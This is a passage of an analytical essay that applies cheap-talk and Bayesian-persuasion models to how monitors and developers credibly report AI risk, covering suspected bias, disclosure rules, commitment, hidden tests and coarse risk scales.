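Since m must lie halfway between L and H, its only possible value is about 0.41. The unbiased monitor therefore says "high" when the risk is about 0.41 or more, and the alarmist says it when the risk is about 0.21 or more. The audience's response is about 0.17 after "low" (L) and 0.65 after "high" (H).

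If the audience fully trusted the unbiased monitor, the line would be at 0.5 and the responses would be 0.25 and 0.75. The monitor could also report exact figures instead of choosing between two words, because the audience could believe them.

The next table shows how the two-word scale changes as suspicion grows. The typical miss is again in points out of 100.

| Chance that the monitor is an alarmist | Unbiased monitor says "high" from | Alarmist says "high" from | Response to "low" | Response to "high" | Typical miss |
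|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | – | 0.25 | 0.75 | 14.4 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 15.2 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 16.4 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 18.7 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 21.2 |
| 100% | – | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 24.7 |

A 10 per cent suspicion of bias does little damage to a two-word scale, but it matters more to a monitor that wants many levels. In the middle of a longer scale, where both types use every level in full, each level has to be wider than the one below it by four times the average bias the audience suspects. A 1 in 10 chance of a bias of 0.2 averages 0.02, so each of those levels must be 0.08 wider than the one below it, just as with a known bias of 0.02. The ends of the scale follow different rules, because an alarmist reaches the bottom before an unbiased monitor does.

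### Who pays for the suspicion

An alarmist can raise the average response to its announcements when the audience only suspects its bias, but not when the audience knows it, and this lowers the average response to an unbiased monitor. If the audience thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitor is an alarmist, the alarmist gets an average response of 0.55, although its evidence averages 0.50, and the unbiased monitor gets 0.45. The audience is right on average over the two types, but it overreacts to the alarmist and underreacts to the unbiased monitor because it doesn't know which one it is listening to.

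Suspicion also makes the audience react more to reassuring news than to alarming news. Before any announcement, the audience in the example would respond at 0.50. Announcing "low" lowers that response by 0.33, while "high" raises it by only 0.15. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, derived this pattern for investors, who worry about too much optimism and therefore react more to bad news than to good. His model also predicts that the difference grows with the investor's suspicion. He tested both predictions on a large database of earnings forecasts, and the evidence supported them.

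Morgan and Stocken also show that, under certain conditions, an honest analyst, meaning one whose interests match the investor's, can credibly convey unfavourable information but never favourable information. For an AI monitor that people suspect of alarmism, the equivalent of a favourable stock report is a warning. Even if the monitor is honest, it may be able to report low risk credibly and in some detail but unable to report high risk without the audience discounting it.

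The example with a 50 per cent suspicion has an equilibrium with six levels. The unbiased monitor uses four levels, each about 5 points wide, for evidence below 0.20, a fifth level for evidence from 0.20 to 0.44, and a sixth for everything above that. The alarmist never announces the lowest four, since even with evidence of 0 it wants a response of 0.2, and the fifth level gives it 0.22. An audience that hears one of the lowest four therefore knows that the monitor is unbiased and can believe the detail. But the top level mixes honest warnings with exaggerated ones and still covers more than half the scale. The four extra levels reduce the typical miss only from 18.7 points to 17.5.

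Evidence from brokerages fits the idea that bias is concentrated in the highest category. Hefei Wang compared analysts whose employers had underwriting ties to the company with analysts who had none, and found that their recommendations differed only in the "Strong Buy" category. The recommendations of underwriters' analysts also performed worse when the underlying uncertainty was greater. That is discouraging for AI, because the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Boston 25 News, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous".

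The opposite happens when people suspect a developer of playing down risk. They take its warnings seriously and discount its all-clears. A statement such as Amodei's in September 2026 should therefore be unusually convincing, but only to listeners who have this suspicion, because he heads a company that loses sales when it slows down. Listeners who share Sacks's suspicion will expect the same statement whether the danger is large or small.

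These results concern a single announcement. A monitor that expects to make many also has to consider its reputation. Stephen Morris showed in 2001 that honest advisers may avoid a message altogether if it would make them look biased. But Meng (2015), in *Analyst Reputation, Communication, and Information Acquisition*, finds that concern for reputation can make even misaligned analysts truthful if analysts choose how carefully to investigate.

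### Why declaring an interest may not help

The obvious remedy, having the monitor state its bias, may not work. In the model of *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), a single expert has either a high or a low bias. The expert makes a free, uncheckable statement about which it has, then learns the evidence and gives advice. The paper shows that no equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomizing) reveals the bias, except in the trivial case where the listener ignores the advice anyway.

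A monitor with a bias of 0.12 gains a lot by lying about it. If it admits the bias, it can use two levels and has an expected loss of 0.050. If it claims a bias of only 0.04 and the audience believes it, it can use the four-level scale that goes with that claim, and its loss falls to 0.023. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that the audience cannot make both types honest by offering a finer scale, as far as the bias allows, to experts who admit a high bias. Whichever scales the audience offers, at least one of the two types prefers to lie about its bias.

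A law could compel the declaration instead. The San Francisco Fed's *Security Analysts and Regulatory Reform* describes such a rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in April 2003. In each research report, analysts must either certify that no one paid them for it, directly or indirectly, or state the size and source of the payment.

A rule like this can reduce communication even when it reveals the bias accurately. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare an expert who must disclose a bias with one whose listener has to guess it. They find that in many situations both the expert and the listener do better without disclosure, and that in some of them mandatory disclosure prevents meaningful communication altogether. Hiding the bias lets the more biased type of expert communicate more precisely, and it may do the same for the less biased type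 if the possible biases point in different directions.

A monitor with a large bias of unknown direction shows how this can happen. Suppose it is equally likely to want a response 0.3 stronger or 0.3 weaker than the audience does. If a law reveals which, the audience learns nothing from the monitor's announcements, because a known bias of 0.25 or more rules out even two levels. The typical miss is almost 29 points. Without the law, announcements of "low" and "high" can still be informative. The alarmist monitor says "high" when the risk is at least 0.2, while the reassuring monitor says it only when the risk is at least 0.8. The audience responds at 0.34 to "low" and 0.66 to "high", and the typical miss falls to 24 points. Both types of monitor also gain, because their expected loss falls from 0.173 to 0.090.

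The scale works because the two possible exaggerations partly cancel out. "High" may come from an alarmist with evidence of 0.25, and "low" may come from a reassuring monitor with evidence of 0.75, so the audience responds moderately to both words. These moderate responses give each type a reason to use both. Li finds in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* that when the direction of the bias is uncertain, disclosure never benefits either the expert or the decision maker, and that the decision maker does better when the possible biases are more balanced. A monitor may therefore be more informative when its critics are evenly split over whether it is alarmist or complacent than when everyone places it on the same side.

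Disclosure can still help when the audience suspects a bias in only one direction. In the earlier example, where the monitor is unbiased or has a bias of 0.2, reliable disclosure would let an unbiased monitor report exact figures, while an alarmist would still use two levels, divided at 0.10. Averaged over both cases, the typical miss would be 17.4 points, compared with 18.7 for the two-word scale without disclosure and 17.5 for the six-level scale. All the benefit comes from cases where the monitor is unbiased. When it is an alarmist, disclosure raises the typical miss from about 21 points under the two-word scale to 24.7. A disclosure rule is therefore most useful when many suspected monitors are unbiased and can prove it.

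The result also depends on the kind of information the adviser has. In *Advisors with hidden motives* (Onuchic, 2025), the adviser has evidence about an object's value and decides how much of it to show a potential buyer. A rule that forces advisers to reveal their motives may or may not make them show more evidence, depending on the curvature of the buyer's demand. A monitor that can release test results selectively is closer to this adviser than to one who can only talk.

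### When investors are listening too

Most AI announcements have more than one audience. A developer that describes a dangerous capability to a regulator is usually also telling its investors that it has built something powerful. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how a second audience affects credibility in a small model with two possible states of the world and two listeners. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants to match the state.

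Credibility depends on what the speaker gains or loses when a listener acts on the truth instead of its opposite. In private, a speaker is credible to a listener only if, in either state, it doesn't lose when that listener acts on the truth. In public, it is enough that the speaker's total gain from both listeners is not negative in either state. A speaker that would be honest with each listener in private would also be honest in public, but the reverse isn't always true.

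The next table applies this to a developer whose new system is either dangerous or safe. The numbers are invented, and a negative number means the developer would rather that audience believed the opposite of the truth.

| Situation | State | Gain from regulator | Gain from investors | Sum | Credible in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors reward power | Dangerous | −3 | +5 | +2 | Yes |
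| | Safe | +3 | −2 | +1 | |
| Investors want the truth | Dangerous | −1 | +3 | +2 | Yes |
| | Safe | +3 | +1 | +4 | |
| Investors fear danger | Dangerous | +1 | −4 | −3 | No |
| | Safe | +1 | +4 | +5 | |

Where investors reward power, neither audience could believe the developer in private, because it would tell the regulator that every system was safe and the investors that every system was powerful. In public both audiences hear the same claim, and the developer's incentives to mislead them conflict, so telling the truth becomes its best choice in both states. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. Their example is a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands, so it would like to look rich to the rating agency and poor to the union.

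Where investors want the truth, a developer that would be honest with them in private but not with the regulator will be honest with both in public, provided its relationship with investors matters more than the temptation to mislead the regulator. Farrell and Gibbons call this *one-sided discipline*. Where investors fear danger, a developer that would admit the danger to the regulator in private, perhaps because it wants help fixing the problem, will not admit it in public if doing so would lose it its funding. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*, and they mention summit meetings as a possible example, since negotiators who have to speak in public may only posture.

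Whether a public warning deserves more trust than a private one therefore depends on what the other audience wants to hear. A regulator should check how investors reacted the last time the developer admitted danger. If they lowered their valuation of the company, the regulator will probably learn more from a confidential report. If they raised it, a public statement is more credible, because the developer can't tell the regulator one thing and its investors another.

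Mutual discipline makes honesty possible, but the developer may prefer to stay silent. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If both employees think their chances are good enough to stay, the boss keeps both by revealing nothing but would lose one by making an honest announcement. A developer is in the same position if the regulator already assumes its system is safe and investors already assume it is powerful. With the payoffs from the first situation, the developer gets 5 from silence if its system is dangerous and 3 if it is safe, but only 2 and 1 from a credible announcement.

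## What a monitor would announce if it could bind itself

Every monitor so far has chosen its words after seeing the evidence. To find out how much of the coarseness comes from this freedom, we can leave the bias as it is and take the freedom away. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, analyse a sender with full commitment, which must follow a rule that it chose before seeing the evidence. The audience is rational, sees the rule and knows that the sender chose it for its own benefit. (An audience could also bind itself, by fixing its responses in advance, but here only the monitor does so.)

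### A monitor that would reveal everything

For the monitor with squared losses and a constant bias b of 0.04, expected loss is still the residual error plus b². No rule can change b², because the audience's response averages 0.5 under all of them. The monitor therefore does best by announcing the exact evidence every time, which cuts the residual error to zero, so the four-level scale is coarse only because the monitor can't commit to a rule. With commitment, its expected loss is 0.0016, compared with about 0.0148 under cheap talk with four levels. The audience gains just as much, because its own loss falls from 0.0132 to zero.

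If the monitor could bind itself, it would still reveal everything with a larger bias. This holds even at a bias of 0.3, where it could not make even two words credible as cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the fixed part of a disagreement as a sunk cost because it is the same under every rule.

The monitor would still be tempted to break the rule. If its evidence were 0.40, it would prefer to announce 0.44, and it would gain 0.0016 on that occasion if the audience believed the announcement. Being believed in general is worth 0.0132 per announcement, about eight times as much.

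A disagreement about how strongly to react to evidence can instead lead a monitor to reveal nothing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a lobbyist decides what study to commission for a politician. If the response the lobbyist wants rises by more than half a point for each point of evidence, the lobbyist commissions a study that reveals everything. If it rises by less than half a point, the lobbyist commissions no study. A monitor that wanted a response of 0.5 to the weakest evidence and 0.8 to the strongest would fall below that threshold. Its expected loss would be 0.063 if it revealed everything and 0.030 if it revealed nothing, so it would bind itself to silence.

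Real industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, which this example doesn't predict. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended readers may not be fully rational, that the sponsors may be unable to promise not to distort the results, or that the sponsors' interests differ from those in the example.

### A monitor that would choose two levels

Commitment has the opposite effect when the audience makes either one large change or none, and the monitor always wants the change. Suppose the only question is whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself. The government puts the probability at 0.3 and will slow AI development only if its estimate rises to at least 0.5. The monitor wants a slowdown whether or not the acceleration has begun. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers for a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at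 least as likely as innocence.

Without commitment, the only equilibrium outcome is that the government ignores the monitor, as Kamenica and Lin (2024) note in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. If an announcement could bring about a slowdown, the monitor would make it every time, so hearing it would leave the probability at 0.3.

If the monitor could bind itself to the truth, the government would slow development in 30 per cent of cases. But the monitor can do better by saying "high" whenever there is acceleration and also in a share q of the cases without it. The probability of acceleration after "high" is then

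0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This equals 0.5 when q is 3/7. The monitor therefore says "high" in 60 per cent of cases, half of them false alarms, and the government slows development each time it hears "high". The monitor says "low" only when there is no acceleration.

No other rule would produce more slowdowns. The government's probabilities after each announcement must average 0.3, its starting probability, and it slows down only when its probability is at least 0.5. Slowdowns therefore can't occur in more than 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, of cases.

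The government gains nothing from this scale. If it never slowed development, it would be right in the 70 per cent of cases without acceleration. If it follows the announcements, it is right in the 30 per cent with acceleration and the 40 per cent where the monitor announces "low", also 70 per cent in total. It follows them because "high" leaves it indifferent between slowing development and not slowing it.

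Closer agreement can make the announcements even less informative. If the government were willing to act at a probability of 0.4, the monitor would say "high" in 75 per cent of all cases and would raise a false alarm in 64 per cent of those without acceleration. Under cheap talk with a constant bias, closer agreement instead allows the monitor to report finer levels.

The monitor doesn't need to randomize its announcements to follow such a rule. It could choose an oversensitive test that always detects acceleration but also gives a false positive in three out of seven cases without it. With graded evidence, it needs no randomness at all. Suppose that evidence is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and that the government slows development only if its best estimate is at least 0.7. If the monitor reported exact figures, the government would slow development in 30 per cent of cases.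 If the monitor binds itself to say "high" from 0.4 upwards, the government's best estimate on hearing "high" is 0.7, so it slows development in 60 per cent of cases.

In both versions commitment creates the coarse scale, so an outsider can't conclude from a two-level scale that the monitor lacks commitment. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite earlier work by Rayo and Segal, who also found that a sender with commitment will generally group different states into coarse categories. Guo and Spiess study algorithms that select facts for a human decision-maker. They find that the best rule for people who allow for the selection can work arbitrarily badly for people who take the facts at face value, which is a reason for caution about rules designed for sophisticated readers.

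Kamenica and Lin show that, when there are finitely many states and responses, and apart from exceptional cases, a monitor gains from commitment if and only if its best rule involves randomness. Suppose the best rule always gave the same announcement for the same evidence, but on some evidence the monitor would prefer the response to a different announcement. It could then make that other announcement on a tiny share of those occasions, too rarely to change the audience's responses, and do better than under the supposedly best rule. So if the best rule has no randomness, the monitor never wants to depart from it and does not need commitment.

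This argument fails when losses are squared, because even a rare exaggeration then moves the audience's response a little. The monitor's best rule in that case is to report the exact evidence. This rule involves no randomness, but the monitor still needs commitment to be believed.

Kamenica and Lin apply their analysis to a school that grades its students. If the school would gain by binding itself to a grading policy, the policy it prefers gives different grades to students who are alike in every relevant respect. An AI monitor whose government has only a few possible responses may likewise want to bind itself so that it can treat identical evidence differently. An auditor could forbid this. In the example with two states, the monitor's best remaining rule would be to tell the truth. The monitor would still do better than if it were ignored, and the government would always be right. With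 graded evidence, the auditor would change nothing, because the line at 0.4 already gives identical evidence the same announcement.

### When the rule holds only some of the time

Few institutions are completely bound by their own rules. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender that publishes an official rule, which its staff follow with probability χ. The rest of the time, the leadership sees the evidence and announces whatever it likes. The audience knows χ but can't tell whether a particular announcement came from the rule or the leadership.

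In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the leadership always says "high". In a share 0.7(1 − χ) of all cases it does so when there is no acceleration, and the official rule can't prevent these false alarms. The government will respond to "high" only if false alarms don't outnumber true ones, so

0.7(1 − χ) ≤ 0.3

which means that χ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Above this limit, the monitor can make up for the leadership's interference by adopting a stricter official rule. In cases without acceleration, the rule says "high" with probability 1 − 4/(7χ).

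| Chance that staff follow the rule (χ) | Official rule's false-alarm rate | Probability of acceleration after "high" | Cases with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 4/7 | 0% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 0.49 | 0% |

"High" keeps its full effect until χ reaches 4/7 and then loses it all at once, because even an official rule with no false alarms can no longer raise the probability to 0.5. Before the collapse, the frequency of slowdowns stays the same while the published criteria become stricter, which an outsider could easily mistake for a sign of strength. The monitor bears the whole loss, since the government is right in 70 per cent of cases both before and after the collapse.

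The staff would have to follow the rule more often if the danger were rarer or the government demanded more proof. If the starting probability were 0.1 instead of 0.3, they would have to follow it at least eight times in nine. If the starting probability stayed at 0.3 but the government acted only at a probability of 0.75, the minimum would be six times in seven.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, when a sender cares only about the response, a collapse can occur at some starting belief and some value of χ if the sender gains at all from commitment. It rarely occurs close to χ = 1, so very slight doubt about an otherwise independent institution usually does little harm. For squared losses and a constant bias, they cite a 2021 result by Min that even a small chance of commitment makes both sides better off than none.

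Weaker commitment can even help the audience. In another of Lipnowski and colleagues' examples, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports on whether the economy is good or bad, which are equally likely. The firm makes a large investment of 2 if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small investment of 1 if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and no investment if it is at most 1/4. A fully independent bank would issue reports that move this probability to either 3/4 or 1/4. The firm then invests 1.5 on average, but its expected profit is 1/4, the same as without any report.

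If the bank is independent only two times in three, that report no longer persuades the firm to make the large investment. The leader has to commission a report that fully reveals the state of the economy, so that a favourable announcement still brings the probability to 3/4 despite possible interference. Average investment falls to 4/3, while the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is independent any less often, the leader can do no better than reveal nothing. When a middle response is available, a sender with full commitment thus has a reason to hide information, and a moderate loss of trust forces the sender to reveal it.

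All these calculations assume that an exactly indifferent audience will do what the sender wants. The assumption is mostly harmless under full commitment, because a monitor could raise slightly fewer false alarms, pushing the probability just above 0.5, and lose almost nothing. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a sequel by the same three economists, examines the issue and extends the analysis to limited commitment. Kamenica and Lin report its finding that, with finitely many states and responses, the sender's full-commitment payoff is generally the only one it can get in equilibrium.

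### What can take the place of commitment

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, divide commitment into three parts: the audience knows which tests the sender ran, the sender publishes all the results, and the sender can't falsify them. Kamenica and Gentzkow had already shown that full publication is unnecessary if the other two hold, because an audience that knows a test took place can treat silence as a sign that the sender is hiding the result. One of their examples is the registration of clinical trials, which major medical journals require before a trial enrols anyone. An AI monitor could similarly register its tasks and scoring method before testing a new system.

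Arieli and Stewart also drop the requirement that the audience know which tests took place. Their sender privately runs as many tests as it can, then shows whichever results it likes. Suppose the monitor in the two-state example is equally likely to be able to run one test or two. It uses a test that always detects acceleration, and it publishes a positive result if it gets one. A second attempt raises the chance of a false positive, and the government allows for this, so the monitor needs a stricter test, with a false-alarm rate of 32 per cent instead of 43. Averaged over the two possibilities, it still gets a false positive in 3/7 of the cases without acceleration, so it obtains its slowdown in 60 per cent of all cases, as with full commitment.

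The result assumes that the monitor can always run at least one test, can design it freely, and can't fake the findings. The government must also be able to punish unexpected disclosures with a response that the monitor likes no better than any it would get under its plan. Here, that response is refusing to slow development. Even if these assumptions hold for a real monitor, it recovers only its own best outcome, and in this example the government still learns nothing of value.

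A monitor that already has its evidence may be able to prove true but incomplete statements about it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies such a sender, assuming that it cares only about the response, which comes from a finite list. According to the paper, the sender can match its full-commitment payoff only if one of its best rules involves no randomness and never gives it less than it would get by revealing the exact truth. The graded example meets both conditions. A monitor with evidence of 0.9 can prove that its evidence is at least 0.4, which is enough to get its slowdown, while one with evidence of 0.3 can't prove this.

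In the example with two states, the monitor's best rule is random, and proof can't replace commitment. The monitor can prove acceleration whenever it is real, and only then, so slowdowns fall to 30 per cent of cases and the government is always right. This makes verifiable evidence much better for the government than a binding rule. Titova and Zhang show that the sender can still get its full-commitment payoff if a random device decides which statements it can prove.

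Sometimes an audience can't check any single announcement but can count how often the monitor makes each one. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a rule credible if the sender can't gain by rearranging its announcements without changing how often it makes each one. They show that every rule is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. A monitor that always wants a slowdown and must say "high" in 60 per cent of cases doesn't care which cases those are, so it has no reason to break its rule.

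The same kind of check would make exact figures credible for the monitor with squared losses and a bias of 0.04. Suppose the evidence is 0.40 in one quarter and 0.50 in the next, and the monitor swaps the two announcements. Its total loss rises from 0.0032 to 0.0232, because the average response stays the same while each response fits the evidence worse. No other rearrangement would help it. But the audience must know how often each figure should appear, and it needs a long series of announcements to compare with those frequencies. A monitor that reports quarterly produces 40 announcements in ten years, and the distribution of AI risk is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

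An earlier version of the paper, *Credible Persuasion* (2022), finds that counting announcements doesn't help in settings with adverse selection, such as a market where the sellers of the worst goods are the most eager to sell. An AI developer might be in this position if its most dangerous systems were also its most profitable. If it could issue only a fixed number of all-clears, it would want to use them for those systems.

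An audience can learn more from a record that includes what actually happened. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) considers a sender whose rule binds only with some probability, as in the model with χ. The audience doesn't know the sender's preferences or its rule, but a trusted certifier publishes a sample of past recommendations with the true state in each case. The audience doesn't need to work out which recommendations followed the rule. If "high" coincided with acceleration often enough in the sample, the audience can reasonably respond to the next "high".

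This works only if the sender cannot influence the sample and if the arrangement that produced it remains unchanged afterwards. Zhang and Li take the arrangement as given and don't explain why a sender would adopt it. With an AI monitor, it may also be impossible to tell, even years later, whether a past "high" was right.

If the sender does influence its record, its concern for future credibility can replace a binding rule. *Persuasion for the long run*, by Best and Quigley, finds that a detailed public record often forces the audience to punish the sender in a way that hurts both, even when everyone can judge its accuracy perfectly. A record that shows only coarse summary statistics avoids this harm and can support the full-commitment outcome. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) shows that, over a long series of announcements, a sender can achieve the payoffs of a model with partial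 commitment even if the audience never receives feedback.

### When extra tests undo a public one

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender using its best rule would never want to run further tests if it had to publish the results. That result does not cover tests the sender can hide. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender that commits to one public test and may then privately run more, publishing only the results it likes. Their motivating case is the drug industry, where companies must register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug's approval. Even legal duties to publish have limited force there. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US regulator, of which about 41 per cent did so within the one-year limit.

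Their main example has three responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. In AI terms, a government might do nothing if the probability of acceleration is below 1/3, require safety audits from 1/3, and halt development from 2/3. Suppose a public test brings the probability to 1/3, which is just enough for audits. The government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitor can also run a private test that settles the question. A monitor that had confirmed acceleration would publish the result and get a halt. If the monitor publishes nothing, the government's estimate therefore falls to 0.2, and it no longer requires audits.

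Dai and colleagues show that even a stricter public test can't give the monitor its full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium if (1) the audience is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the monitor can run and (2) the monitor could gain by selective disclosure after its best public test. A two-level scale like the one with probabilities of 0 and 0.5 doesn't meet the second condition, because after "high" the monitor already has its slowdown, and after "low" a further test would find no acceleration. Hidden tests mainly threaten the middle levels, where stronger evidence could still bring a stronger response. A monitor that follows its public procedure perfectly may therefore be believed at the top and bottom of its scale but not in between.

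The apparent conflict with Arieli and Stewart's result comes mostly from different assumptions about what the audience may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Their main theorem allows the audience to believe almost anything, even things the published results rule out. When they require beliefs to fit the published results, they need an extra condition. For a sender that cares only about the response, that condition is equivalent to the one Dai and colleagues use.

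Hidden tests do no damage if the audience knows how many the sender can run. A monitor that can run at most two more could run two that reveal nothing and publish both, proving that it had hidden no others. Dai and colleagues find that being nearly certain of the number works almost as well. An independent auditor could therefore help preserve an AI monitor's announcements in the middle of the scale by counting its test runs, even without seeing the results.

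## How to tell a forced scale from a chosen one

A monitor that can commit in advance to how it will report may choose a coarse scale to persuade its audience, but most designers of coarse scales would give more ordinary reasons. They may expect the audience to do only a few different things, know that their measurements are too rough for fine distinctions, or doubt that readers have time for such detail. Sometimes several organizations need a common signal to act on, or a law has to state when a duty begins. The coarseness is chosen in all these cases, because the audience would have believed finer announcements. From the outside, these scales can look just like one that is coarse because the audience distrusts the monitor.

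### Ordinary reasons for few levels

An audience gains nothing from a scale with more levels than it has possible responses. Suppose a government can take no action, require safety audits or halt AI research, and on a ten-level scale it would require audits at levels 4, 5 and 6. If the designer merges these levels, the government's expected loss from each response at the merged level is a weighted average of its expected losses from that response at the old levels. Audits gave the smallest loss at each old level, so they also give the smallest average. The merger leaves every decision unchanged, and repeating it for the other two responses reduces the scale to three levels. This holds only if the list of responses is complete. A government that has to book auditors months ahead also needs to know when the evidence is approaching the threshold for requiring audits.

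A second reason is that the measurement can't separate neighbouring values. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it expects the model to complete half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, METR estimated at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or about 2.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of leading models doubled every four months in METR's original results, so the interval covers roughly eleven months of progress. On a scale with new levels starting at 8, 16 and 32 hours, the model could belong to any of the three levels.

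METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses. Even for weaker models, the error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and METR (2026) advises readers not to treat differences of 10 or 20 per cent between models as meaningful.

Fine levels on a rough measurement would show changes that hadn't happened. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points on the 100-point scale. Two independent measurements of the same system would then fall in different levels about four times in five with twenty equal levels, but only about one time in three with four. But noise alone doesn't make finer announcements unbelievable. An unbiased monitor can publish its estimate with an error bar, as METR does, and a careful reader will learn more from that than from a level.

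If noise makes a scale coarse, better measurement should allow a finer one. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. But the models keep improving too. METR added much longer tasks in November, so the interval for Mythos Preview comes from an older set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

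Readers' attention is also limited, and each added level helps them less than the one before. For an unbiased monitor with N equal levels, the typical miss is 28.9/N points. A second level cuts it from 28.9 to 14.4, a fifth from 7.2 to 5.8, and a tenth from 3.2 to 2.9. If each level takes a busy minister the same effort to learn, the effort soon outweighs the benefit of adding another. This limits only the summary, since the designer can still put the estimates in an annex for specialists.

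To coordinate, developers need a visible line rather than a precise figure. Suppose two developers each gain 2 if both pause, lose 1 if they pause alone and get 0 if they carry on. Each will pause only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too. If the monitor publishes a figure of 63, each has to guess whether the other considers that high enough. They don't have to guess if both have said they will pause at Level 3 and the monitor announces Level 3. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a common standard for AI risk categories would similarly give companies and regulators a focal point, an option that each expects the others to settle on.

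Lawmakers and companies also need to say when a duty begins. Caputo and colleagues want each tier to have safeguards fixed in advance and definite thresholds that trigger them. They say the number of tiers and the placement of the cut-offs should depend on how much risk society will tolerate. They prefer numerical estimates where possible, and suggest basing tiers on scenarios when the error bars are too wide.

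Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives criteria for placing such lines. Under the commitments he describes, a developer whose model reaches a tripwire capability must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. He looks for capabilities that call for difficult safeguards and that, without them, would carry a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. One candidate is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. He sees no clear need for a tripwire where an easy fix would do, because developers can apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. On this approach, a scale needs only as many levels as there are difficult safeguards to prepare.

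### When noise and bias combine

Noise can reduce the number of levels a biased monitor can credibly use. Suppose a test gives the true value half the time and an unrelated random number the other half, and the monitor can't tell which it has received. After a reading of 0.9, its best estimate is 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and the overall average of 0.5. Its honest estimates therefore range only from 0.25 to 0.75, although the true value can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

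With squared losses, the earlier formulas still apply with this estimate in place of the evidence, but the estimate's range is only half as long. A bias of 0.04 is 8 per cent of that range, so it has the same effect as a bias of 0.08 under perfect measurement, and the number of levels drops from four to three. The lines between the levels are at estimates of about 0.26 and 0.42.

If the estimates are spread evenly over a range of length r, the monitor can use N levels only if

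b < r / (2N(N − 1))

For b = 0.04, r must be above 0.96 for four levels, 0.48 for three and 0.16 for two. A little noise therefore removes the fourth level, though that level was only one point wide without noise.

In this example the scale shrinks from four levels to three while the monitor's bias stays the same, though an outsider might conclude that the bias had grown. The typical miss is 26.3 points with both noise and bias. Removing the bias would lower it only to 25.0, while removing the noise would lower it to 11.5, so better tests would help the audience far more than a more neutral monitor.

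Having few possible responses makes a biased monitor easier to believe. Suppose the government can respond only at 0, 0.5 or 1, so it would switch responses when the evidence reaches 0.25 and 0.75. A monitor with a bias of 0.04 would prefer it to switch at 0.21 and 0.71. The government can still follow the monitor's announcements, because evidence between those two points averages 0.46, which is closer to 0.5 than to either of the other responses. The three levels remain credible for any bias below 0.25. If the government could adjust its response freely, three levels would require a bias below 1/12.

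A real scale may have several causes at once. If the government has only three possible responses and suspicion of the monitor would allow five credible levels, removing the suspicion won't change any decision. If the government later acquires seven responses, suspicion becomes the limit, even though nobody's motives have changed.

### What each cause predicts

The following six tests can help to separate the causes. Coordination and legal triggers share a column because both depend on a fixed line.

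| Test | Suspected bias | Few responses | Noise | Limited attention | Shared or legal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the monitor publish data that outsiders can check? | No, or only in part | Either way | Yes, with wide error bars | Yes, behind the summary | Yes, at least near the line |
| 2. Where do the cut-offs fall? | Levels widen in the direction of the bias | Where the best response changes | At least an error bar apart | At even or memorable intervals | At the agreed or legal line |
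| 3. Do recipients with the same interests get finer reports? | Yes | Only if they have more responses | No, since nobody has finer knowledge | Specialists do, whatever their interests | Possibly, since it does no harm |
| 4. Does the number of levels in use change with the conflict of interest? | Yes, it rises as the conflict shrinks | No, only with new responses | No, only with better tests | No, only with new readers | No, only with a new agreement or law |
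| 5. Would the monitor accept a binding finer rule? | Yes | It would not care | Only with error bars | Only for an annex | Only if the main line stays |
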